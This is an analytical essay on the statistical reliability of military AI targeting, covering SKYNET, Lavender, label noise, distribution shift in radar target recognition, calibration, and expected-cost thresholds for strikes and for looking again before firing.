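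In January 2015, a US strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. The compound did belong to al-Qaeda, so their deaths were collateral damage, but the case shows that even long surveillance of a building can miss people inside.

Strikes on unnamed people continued in 2025, when US forces began attacking boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. After a Pentagon briefing that October, Representative Sara Jacobs reported that officials said they did not need to identify the people on board. Many lawyers deny that drug smugglers are lawful targets, and better identification would not settle that dispute.

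### SKYNET: seven couriers and 55 million phones

The best-documented attempt to automate this kind of inference is SKYNET, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The Intercept (2015) published two presentations about it from the files leaked by Edward Snowden. The more technical one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. In it, the NSA asks whether it can use a handful of phones belonging to al-Qaeda's couriers to find others that "behave similarly".

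The NSA team computed 80 features for each phone from call and location records. The second NSA presentation gives examples: frequent changes of SIM card or handset, incoming calls only, overnight trips, visits to airports, and regular travel between Peshawar and Lahore. The team then scored about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

The team had only seven known courier phones for training. It held each one out in turn, trained the classifier on the other six and a set of random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the held-out phone scored. It assumed that all 100,000 random phones belonged to non-targets. A simple method that scored phones by their distance from the average courier wrongly flagged at least 20% of other phones at a threshold that missed half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced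 that share to 0.18%.

To get more examples, the team searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the mobile numbers in them that had "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008%, again with half the couriers missed.

Among 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag about 99,000, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but suppose there were 1,000, which seems generous. The classifier would find 500 of them, so about 0.5% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower. Even at the lower rate, there would have to be 8,800 couriers in Pakistan for half the flagged phones to belong to one.

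The NSA team did not propose treating every phone above that threshold as a courier's. It examined the highest-scoring phones and found that 21 of the top 500, and 6 of the top 100, were already under surveillance. A random sample of 100 phones would have included about 0.13 such phones on average, so the classifier did 46 times better than chance in the top 100. It had clearly picked up some pattern that analysts also found suspicious. But this test measures agreement with earlier suspicions and doesn't show who owned the other 479 phones.

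Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received bin Laden's recorded messages for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" did not belong to either group.

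The Intercept noticed that Zaidan was already on a US terrorism watch list, so the suspicion probably came before the score. Letters found in bin Laden's compound discuss Zaidan as a journalist al-Qaeda was willing to deal with. The team therefore seems to have presented a false positive as evidence that its method worked. The score could still be useful for surveillance, since an agency hunting for bin Laden could learn a lot by watching a reporter he sent tapes to, but it would not be grounds for killing the reporter.

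### Did SKYNET lead to strikes?

Neither presentation describes choosing anyone for attack. The second NSA presentation calls for a "human in the loop" to examine the travel reports and decide which leads to pursue. Couriers are often more useful alive because following them leads to the people they serve, which is how the CIA found bin Laden.

The argument for a link is based on how the US used phone data in general. As The Intercept reports, other leaked documents show that metadata, the record of who called whom and from where, often helped identify drone targets. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but added that the agency did not use Americans' call records that way.

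In a 2016 Ars Technica article, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The science writer Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the evidence did not support this. Indeed, the figure of 99,000 false alarms was calculated for a threshold and does not count people the US attacked.

Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist from New York, sued the US government together. In 2018 a district judge dismissed Zaidan's claims, finding that any connection between SKYNET and a list of people to kill was speculation, but let Kareem's proceed. Those ended after the government invoked state secrets, as SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* recounts. The NSA did not tell SPYSCAPE whether it still used the programme. On the public evidence, SKYNET produced leads for surveillance, but the courts did not resolve whether any of those leads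 ended in a strike, and this remains unknown.

### Lavender's scores

Nobody has published the technical documents for Lavender, an Israeli military system, but people who used it say that it fed directly into air strikes. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting.

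According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known operatives. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests features for it, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

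Israel had previously reserved strikes on private homes for senior commanders, and an officer assembled the evidence on each commander. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the army extended the policy to every operative of the armed wing, including junior ones whom it had never routinely tracked. Officers could not research each person on a list that long. Abraham reports that, at its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

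That number depended on the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that on days when the list ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the list. This is the effect in the table above, where the names added last are the least likely to be correct.

### The 10% error estimate

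About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of the selections correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. Critics and defenders have since cited the 10% error rate.

The 10% error rate is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, so it corresponds to a precision of 90% and should not be used as the false positive rate in the base-rate formula. If it held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. In a population of 2.3 million, that implies a false positive rate of only about 0.16%. Such a low rate is possible, but it would be impressive for a group whose junior members Israel had not been tracking.

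Sampling error is a minor concern. With a sample of 400 people, the 95% confidence interval for the system's error rate would run from about 7% to 13%. The threshold is a bigger concern, because the check applied only to the one in use that day, and the army later lowered it.

It is also not entirely clear what the staff were checking. Abraham describes the 90% in one place as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and elsewhere says that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. These are different tests because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which would train the software to flag people like them.

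### Phones, homes and 20 seconds

Lavender scored people, but the army tracked phones, so even a correct score could lead to an attack on the wrong person. People in Gaza often changed phones, lost them or gave them to relatives. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had passed a phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. This is an error of data association, as when the Vincennes attached the wrong code to an airliner. It is unclear whether the 10% error rate includes such errors. If the sample check tested only whether the named person belonged to Hamas, they are additional to the 10%.

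A companion tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one entered the family home. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike there, usually at night, because a home was the easiest place to find someone. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

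The family's deaths are collateral damage if the man was a militant, but if the phone had changed hands, everyone in the house died because of a misidentification. Sometimes the intended target was not at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, and warned that neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own to place a particular person in a building. Power cuts and damaged networks in Gaza made the tower data worse.

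The remaining safeguard was a person. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly listening to whether the voice was male. Since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, a female voice meant an error. The check could catch a phone that a man had given to his wife, but not one that he had given to his brother. (Experiments on how well people review a machine's suggestions bear on this too.)

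Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that a junior militant did not justify an analyst's time, and that in war the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s point about revenge and fatigue is serious, but it supports using the score alongside a careful check and doesn't show that 20 seconds was enough.

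### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. It also rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

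The denial that Lavender makes predictions is the weakest part. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said that his unit had used it in Gaza in 2021. He said that his team set the threshold and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The NZ Herald likewise describes Lavender as producing a percentage score for membership of a militant group.

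The claim that Lavender is not a list of confirmed targets may be literally true, since a database can hold candidates whom the rules require an analyst to confirm. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the opposing accounts, includes Israeli academics who see the tools as a preliminary step in that process. The accounts conflict over what confirmation involved in the autumn of 2023. The IDF says its directives require an independent examination, while the officers say confirmation was a check of the target's sex. The directives are poor evidence of what people did under pressure, and the testimony of six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit worked. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, though the available evidence suggests that the tools were used more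 for speed than for accuracy.

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israeli targeting officers were apparently content to act on an 80% probability. If the scores were accurate probabilities, one in five people scored at that level would be misidentified. In the +972 Magazine podcast interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that the New York Times had since confirmed the permission to kill up to 20 civilians with a low-ranking suspect. The host, Ben Reiff, mentioned another of Abraham's investigations, which had revealed an internal Israeli database implying that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure includes both misidentified people and bystanders and covers every kind of attack, so it can't confirm or correct Lavender's 10% error rate.

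*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, claims that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neither argument depends on the exact error rate, for which the Israeli military has published no figure. There is now good evidence that the scoring and home-tracking tools exist, but the 10% and 20-second figures still depend on the officers' accounts.

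### Why doubtful labels make an error rate unreliable

Measuring a classifier's errors requires knowing the right answers. It is easy to check whether a picture shows a cat, but when the question is whether someone belongs to a secret organisation, the answer treated as correct is usually another intelligence judgement. Any mistakes in that judgement affect the measured error rate.

Suppose reviewers check a sample of flagged people. They recognise every real member, but they also accept a share *e* of the wrongly flagged people as members, perhaps because those people's files contain the same suspicious contacts that raised their scores. If the true precision is *p*, the reviewers will measure

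*m* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*, which gives *p* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The table shows what a measured precision of 90% could then mean.

| Wrongly flagged people whom reviewers accept | True precision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the last row, every flagged person is innocent and the reviewers still report 90%. That case is extreme, but nothing in the measurement distinguishes it from the first row. A larger sample would only estimate the same misleading 90% more precisely. For Lavender, *e* would be high if reviewers counted police and civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, or relied on the same phone data as the software. No published account gives the value of *e*.

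Bad labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones out of the 100,000 that the NSA assumed were innocent. If one of the eight belonged to an undiscovered courier, the test counted a correct detection as a false alarm. The detection rate is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers. A classifier that finds four out of seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

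The extra numbers that the NSA took from intelligence reports may not all have belonged to couriers, because a report containing the word "courier" may also mention a courier's cousin, landlord or victim. The team kept only the numbers with interesting travel patterns, so it selected its examples partly by the behaviour that the classifier was supposed to discover. The known couriers were those the agency had managed to find, so the test gives little evidence of how well the classifier would detect couriers who travelled or used their phones differently.

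A trustworthy estimate of the software's accuracy would need people whose status is known from sources other than the data behind the score, such as captured membership rolls checked against interviews. It would also need a random sample of people the software did not flag, to show how many members it missed. Strikes destroy some of this evidence. If a flagged man is killed and recorded as a militant, his case counts as a correct prediction and may become a training example for the next version.

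## Image recognition outside its training conditions

Doubtful labels are a smaller problem in image recognition, but a high test score can still be misleading because it measures performance only on images like those in the test.

### What a recogniser learns from its images

A modern target recogniser is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on labelled images, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the correct label gets a higher score. The training procedure doesn't specify which part of the image the label refers to. If most of the tanks stand on grass and most of the trucks on gravel, the texture of the ground can distinguish them as well as the shape of a turret can. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

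Developers then test the network on images they held back. The test score estimates how often the network is right when an image *x* and its correct label *y* are drawn from P(*x*, *y*), the distribution that produced the training images. A shortcut that works in training also works in this test, so the score doesn't expose it.

If the images were split at random, the held-back ones may even be near copies of the training images. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical.

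### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. There are two ways to factor the joint distribution,

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*),

and they help to separate three kinds of shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of input images, P(*x*), changes, while P(*y* | *x*), the right label for a given image, stays the same. For example, a tank covered in snow should still be labelled a tank, but a network trained in the desert was trained on few images like it. Unlabelled images from the new location are enough to detect this kind of shift.

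In label shift, the class frequencies P(*y*) change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose half the trucks in the training set were military, and the network gives a certain truck a 90% chance of being military, or odds of 9 to 1. In a city where only one truck in 100 is military, the odds need correcting:

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds) = 9 × (1/99) / 1 = 0.09.

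The chance is now about 8%. This is the base-rate problem again, but here the wrong base rate is built into the network's confidence, where it isn't visible. Someone who knows the new frequencies can correct for it without retraining the network.

The third kind, concept shift, changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the image. If an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, an image of one may now show a friendly vehicle. The pixels can be the same as before, so unlabelled images cannot reveal the change, however many there are. Someone has to supply new labels or information from outside the image.

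Real deployments mix all three. A move from Afghanistan to Ukraine brings snow, far more tanks, and vehicles of the same model on both sides.

### MSTAR: recognising the grass

The best-studied example comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. In the 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies in the field still used MSTAR in the early 2020s.

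Under MSTAR's "standard operating conditions", networks train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizon) of 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. They now score about 99%. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the harder "extended operating conditions", which include larger changes of angle, different versions of a vehicle, and moved parts such as a rotated turret. Even these are no longer very hard. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), the best network tested reached 97% on one version with a 13-degree change of angle.

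But both tests leave the background mostly unchanged. Most of the public images come from one location, and researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were scoring well by using ground clutter, the radar echoes from the grass around the vehicle. Shaya repeated the check with a modern network, blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image in both training and testing. Although only a thin frame of grass remained, the network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

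That experiment shows that the grass carries information about the class, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Another network, trained on images of the vehicles alone, scored 98.5%, so the grass wasn't needed. An earlier study by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarises, gives better evidence that a classifier uses the background. When they removed the background clutter from images given to an already trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%. Part of the first fall may have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on blank backgrounds, but a network that relied only on the vehicle should have been much more accurate.

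Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* why this went unnoticed for so long. The clutter around a given vehicle type has a similar texture and relative brightness in the training and test images, so overfitting to clutter does not lower a network's test score.

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR as a replacement, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Its standard split has the same weakness. Shaya's network scored 90.8% on whole images and 63.3% with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The split is also random, so near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets probably raise these scores.

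A different official split uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training and a factory area, a city and woodland for testing. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. When Shaya blanked out the surroundings, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. This probably understates the effect, because the square left visible was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45, so roughly two-thirds of what remained was still ground and shadow.

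Accuracy also falls as the viewing angle moves away from the angles in the training images. Shaya held the number of training images fixed and found average accuracies of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

### Accuracy in military use

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but its own confidence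 was 90%.

Simpson attributed the drop in accuracy to the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the drop. Simpson's brief account also gives no sample size or definition of accuracy. A drop of that size is still believable, because Shaya measured a similar one when only the angle changed.

Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024) reports that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven, the US targeting platform, did so closer to 60% of the time. Experts told the reporter Katrina Manson that Maven's figure could drop to 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when the software was looking for a new type of object.

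Later accounts have stretched these numbers. Air Force Times applies the 60% to objects in general and puts the figure for bad conditions "below 30%". Bloomberg gave no figure for people looking at snowy images, so it's unclear how much of the drop was specific to the software. The percentages also seem to measure how many tanks were found and named correctly, without counting how often Maven reported a tank where there was none.

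False detections were common too. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the project's detections in Somalia in 2017 were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), mentions clouds labelled as school buses, and ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine long after Maven's deployment there. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to dismiss. The same review reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. People look much the same in both countries, so the drop resembles the background effect in the radar experiments.

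Maven could also detect things that people missed. In one test on recorded video, it detected a shepherd walking into view in less than a second, whereas the analyst watching the original operation had taken 40 seconds. A recogniser that raises many false alarms can still be useful for detecting civilians, because mistakenly detecting one only delays a strike.

Retraining on new images can restore much of a model's lost accuracy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or to tanks. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the US team collected satellite images of the column heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the models overnight. Bloomberg counts more than 50 rounds of improvement to the platform in the first ten months. But retraining requires images from the new conditions, so a model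 is likely to perform worst in the first days of a war.

An opponent can also keep changing the conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Much recent work relies on foundation models, large networks that developers first train on huge collections of mostly unlabelled images and then adapt to a task using fewer labelled ones. Developers hope that training on such a wide range of images will teach a network features that still work when conditions change.

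Inkawhich, at the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this on radar images. Models trained on ordinary photographs did badly without further training. One with 6.7 billion parameters scored 6.3% on ATRNet-STAR's change-of-scene test, using a method that gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. Inkawhich then took a much smaller model trained on photographs and continued its training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections. That model scored 20.8% using the same method.

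A second version was also trained on about 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR itself. The table gives both versions' accuracy after a little further training on labelled images.

| What differs between training and test | No earlier exposure to ATRNet-STAR | Earlier exposure to its unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard split) | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 94.0% | 97.6% |
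| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.5% | 95.5% |
| Depression angle | 44.1% | 63.8% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 36.6% | 66.0% |
| Scene | 27.1% | 47.6% |

Changes to the radar's own settings are now a fairly small problem, but changes of viewpoint and scene are still a serious one, and even the best accuracy on a new scene is below 50%. The right-hand column needs to be read with care, because the unlabelled images included some that later appeared in the harder tests. Inkawhich defends this as realistic, and an air force may indeed be able to photograph an area before anyone has labelled what is there. The middle column is a better guide to performance in a surprise deployment.

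More radar training doesn't necessarily make a network rely less on background. Shaya compared an ordinary network with SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Their scores on whole images were almost equal, but when the vehicles were removed, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate, apparently because it had become better at using the terrain. Neither network performed well after the change of scene.

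A standard leaderboard would not show how a model performs outside its training conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, criticises the field's heavy reliance on single accuracy figures, which do not measure generalisation. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) assessed 116 foundation models relevant to radar and found that radar models with a language interface have not been tested enough for reliability outside their training domain.

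Progress on infrared drone imagery is real but partial. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained vehicle detectors on three infrared collections and tested them on two others. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles, raises false alarms or places its boxes badly. The detectors scored 50.8 on one test collection and 25.6 on the other, which drones had filmed from a much lower altitude.

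The team then used an image generator to turn colour photographs from the unfamiliar collections into artificial infrared images, and added these to the training set. The scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4, still lower than with real infrared images from those collections. A colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine has been running, so part of the heat pattern in the artificial image has no basis in the photograph.

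A related TNO group added artificial camouflage to pictures of military vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) report detection gains of 20.1 mAP points on vehicles hidden by real foliage and 14.4 on those under netting. Multi-spectral camouflage is rare in the training data of general image generators, and the gain there was 4.4 points, achieved only after the team adapted the generator with real examples. The photographs were taken close up from the ground, so the gains may not carry over to a drone's view.

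Models that connect images with text can name military vehicles without any special training. But they struggle to locate the vehicle in the scene, according to *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025). The paper therefore pairs these models with a separate detector.

There is little public evidence from weapons themselves. Manson said in March 2026 that target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous US drones described in the book, although the algorithms sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers. Some of the trouble came from late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone, so the poor results are only weak evidence about recognition itself.

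### Detecting an unfamiliar image

A recogniser with a fixed list of classes must assign every image to one of them, even if the image shows something else. Developers can add a test that flags unfamiliar images, and three common tests use numbers that the network already computes.

For each class *k* the network produces a raw score *z*ₖ. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

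*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The simplest test flags an image if its highest *p* is low. The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps their overall level:

*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Familiar images tend to produce large raw scores and therefore low energy.

The last test uses the network's features, the numbers from which the network calculates the raw scores. It measures how far an image's features lie from the average for the predicted class, in units of that class's normal spread. Suppose there are only two features, and tanks average (10, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 in each. An image at (6, 9) is then √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 units, away.

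The network labels all four of these invented images "tank". The tests flag a softmax value below 90%, an energy above −6 or a distance above 3.

| Image | Raw scores (tank, truck, bus) | Highest softmax | Energy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tank | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | −8.0 | 0.7 |
| Badly blurred vehicle | 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 40% | −1.9 | 5.8 |
| Greenhouse | 3, −3, −4 | 99.7% | −3.0 | 6.4 |
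| Tracked excavator | 7.5, 2, 1 | 99.4% | −7.5 | 1.2 |

All three tests flag the blurred vehicle. The energy and distance tests also flag the greenhouse, but it passes the softmax test. Its three raw scores are each exactly five lower than the real tank's, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the two images get the same softmax value.

The excavator passes every check. It has tracks, a heavy body and a long arm, and the network was trained only to tell tanks from trucks and buses, so training did not push it to develop features that separate tanks from excavators. A stricter distance limit would reject more real tanks. If the two features vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a limit of 3 rejects about 1% of real tanks. Lowering it to 1.2, just enough to reject the excavator, would reject 49% of them.

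This weakness is a problem for targeting because the dangerous mistakes involve things that look alike, such as a rocket launcher and a lorry carrying pipes. Concept shift is worse, because a captured tank looks exactly as it did before, even though it now belongs to the other side.

In Shaya's radar work, a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles, 45 degrees apart, and of ten other types at only one of those angles. When tested on the ten types at the angle missing from their training images, it identified 9.0% of the images correctly. It assigned 89.5% to the 30 types, apparently because the look of that angle had become a cue for them. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had training images at the test angle.

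Shaya calls these "confident" misidentifications, but the experiment counted which labels the network chose, not how confident it was, so one of the tests above might have flagged some of them. There is also a check that doesn't depend on the image at all. The operator knows the radar's angle and can compare it with the angles in the training library for each candidate vehicle. Shaya suggests passing images with a large gap to an analyst. (When a system should hold back, and at what cost, is a question of its own.)

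### Confidence under shift

A recogniser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Simpson's recogniser stated 90% confidence but was right 25% of the time. An officer who trusted the stated confidence would expect two errors in a list of 20 missile sites, but there would be about 15.

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-back images. With a temperature of 3, confidence for the ordinary tank drops from 99.7% to 81%. Confidence for the greenhouse also drops to 81%, so the correction still doesn't separate them. A temperature chosen on desert images may also not suit images from other settings.

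Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), partly by adding increasing amounts of blur, noise and similar damage to photographs. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, and temperature scaling on clean images did not prevent it. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks generally kept calibration best, though it still worsened. The photographs showed everyday objects, and the radar studies by Shaya and Inkawhich report accuracy without confidence, so Simpson is unusual in giving both figures for a military recogniser.

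A failure as large as Simpson's should be easy to discover if someone can check a few answers. Suppose an analyst labels ten independent images from the new conditions. A recogniser that is 90% accurate would get three or fewer right about once in 110,000 such trials, while one that is 25% accurate would do so more than three-quarters of the time. The images have to come from the place and season in question and be labelled reliably, which is harder to ensure over enemy territory than on a test range.

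## Deciding when not to act: error costs, thresholds and abstention

An officer deciding whether to fire needs more than a well-calibrated probability. The decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on whether anyone can look again first. A 90% chance that a building is a rocket store may be enough if the rockets could hit a town tonight, but far too little if the building will still be there next week.

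### The threshold for a strike

Let *p* be the probability that a target is lawful, *C* the cost of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of missing a lawful target. A strike is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *M*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

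If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is a 20/21 (about 95%) probability that the target is correctly identified. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

By the same formula, anyone willing to strike at probability *p* treats a wrongful strike as no worse than *p* / (1 − *p*) missed targets. According to The National, Israeli targeting officers were satisfied with a probability of 80%, which implies that they treated a wrongful strike as no worse than 4 missed targets. The Israeli army reportedly approved Lavender at 90% accuracy, which implies a limit of 9 missed targets, and a lower one for the names just above the cut-off.

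Every policy on when to strike implies some ratio between *C* and *M*, whether or not anyone has worked it out. The formula doesn't determine what *C* should be, and many people dislike weighing lives this way. No single threshold suits every target, because *M* is higher for a launcher about to fire than for a clerk, and *C* is higher for a full apartment block than for a lone car.

### Looking again

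An officer can often put off the choice of whether to fire. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed a similar option for classifiers, which can decline to answer at a fixed cost. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the optimal rule for abstaining to Chow's 1970 paper. In targeting, abstaining means holding fire and looking again, at cost *K*.

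If we assume for now that this look always reveals the truth, looking has a lower expected loss than striking when *K* < (1 − *p*) × *C*, and a lower expected loss than leaving the target alone when *K* < *p* × *M*. Looking is therefore the best choice for every *p* between *K*/*M* and 1 − *K*/*C*. With *M* = 1, *C* = 20 and *K* = 0.2, that range runs from 0.20 to 0.99.

Time pressure raises *K*, because the target may escape or attack during the wait. The table keeps *M* at 1 and *C* at 20.

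| Cost of looking again | Leave alone if *p* is | Look again if *p* is | Strike if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 5% | 5% to 99.75% | above 99.75% |
| 0.2 | below 20% | 20% to 99% | above 99% |
| 0.5 | below 50% | 50% to 97.5% | above 97.5% |
| 0.8 | below 80% | 80% to 96% | above 96% |
| 0.96 or more | below 95.2% | never | above 95.2% |

As *K* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the strike threshold drops by only three percentage points, while the range in which the officer should leave the target alone grows by 60 points. With these values, urgency is mainly a reason to let doubtful targets go. It justifies striking them only if *M* is also large, as it would be for a car that may be about to explode in a crowd.

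*K* can also fall during an operation. In Kabul in 2021, late intelligence that the attack had been postponed until the next day made waiting less risky, though the team still feared losing the car. For a building, which can't move, *K* is often little more than the harm from a day's delay.

Real second looks are imperfect. Suppose one gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the target is lawful. An officer who starts at 50% and gets a favourable answer is then at 90%, still short of the 95% threshold, and would hold fire after an unfavourable answer too. Because the look can't change the decision, it isn't worth even a small cost. If the officer does act on the answer, the expected cost is

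*K* + 0.1 × *p* × *M* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At *K* = 0.2, this beats both alternatives only when *p* is between about 76% and 98%. If two such looks had independent errors and both were favourable, they would raise the officer's probability from 50% to almost 99%.

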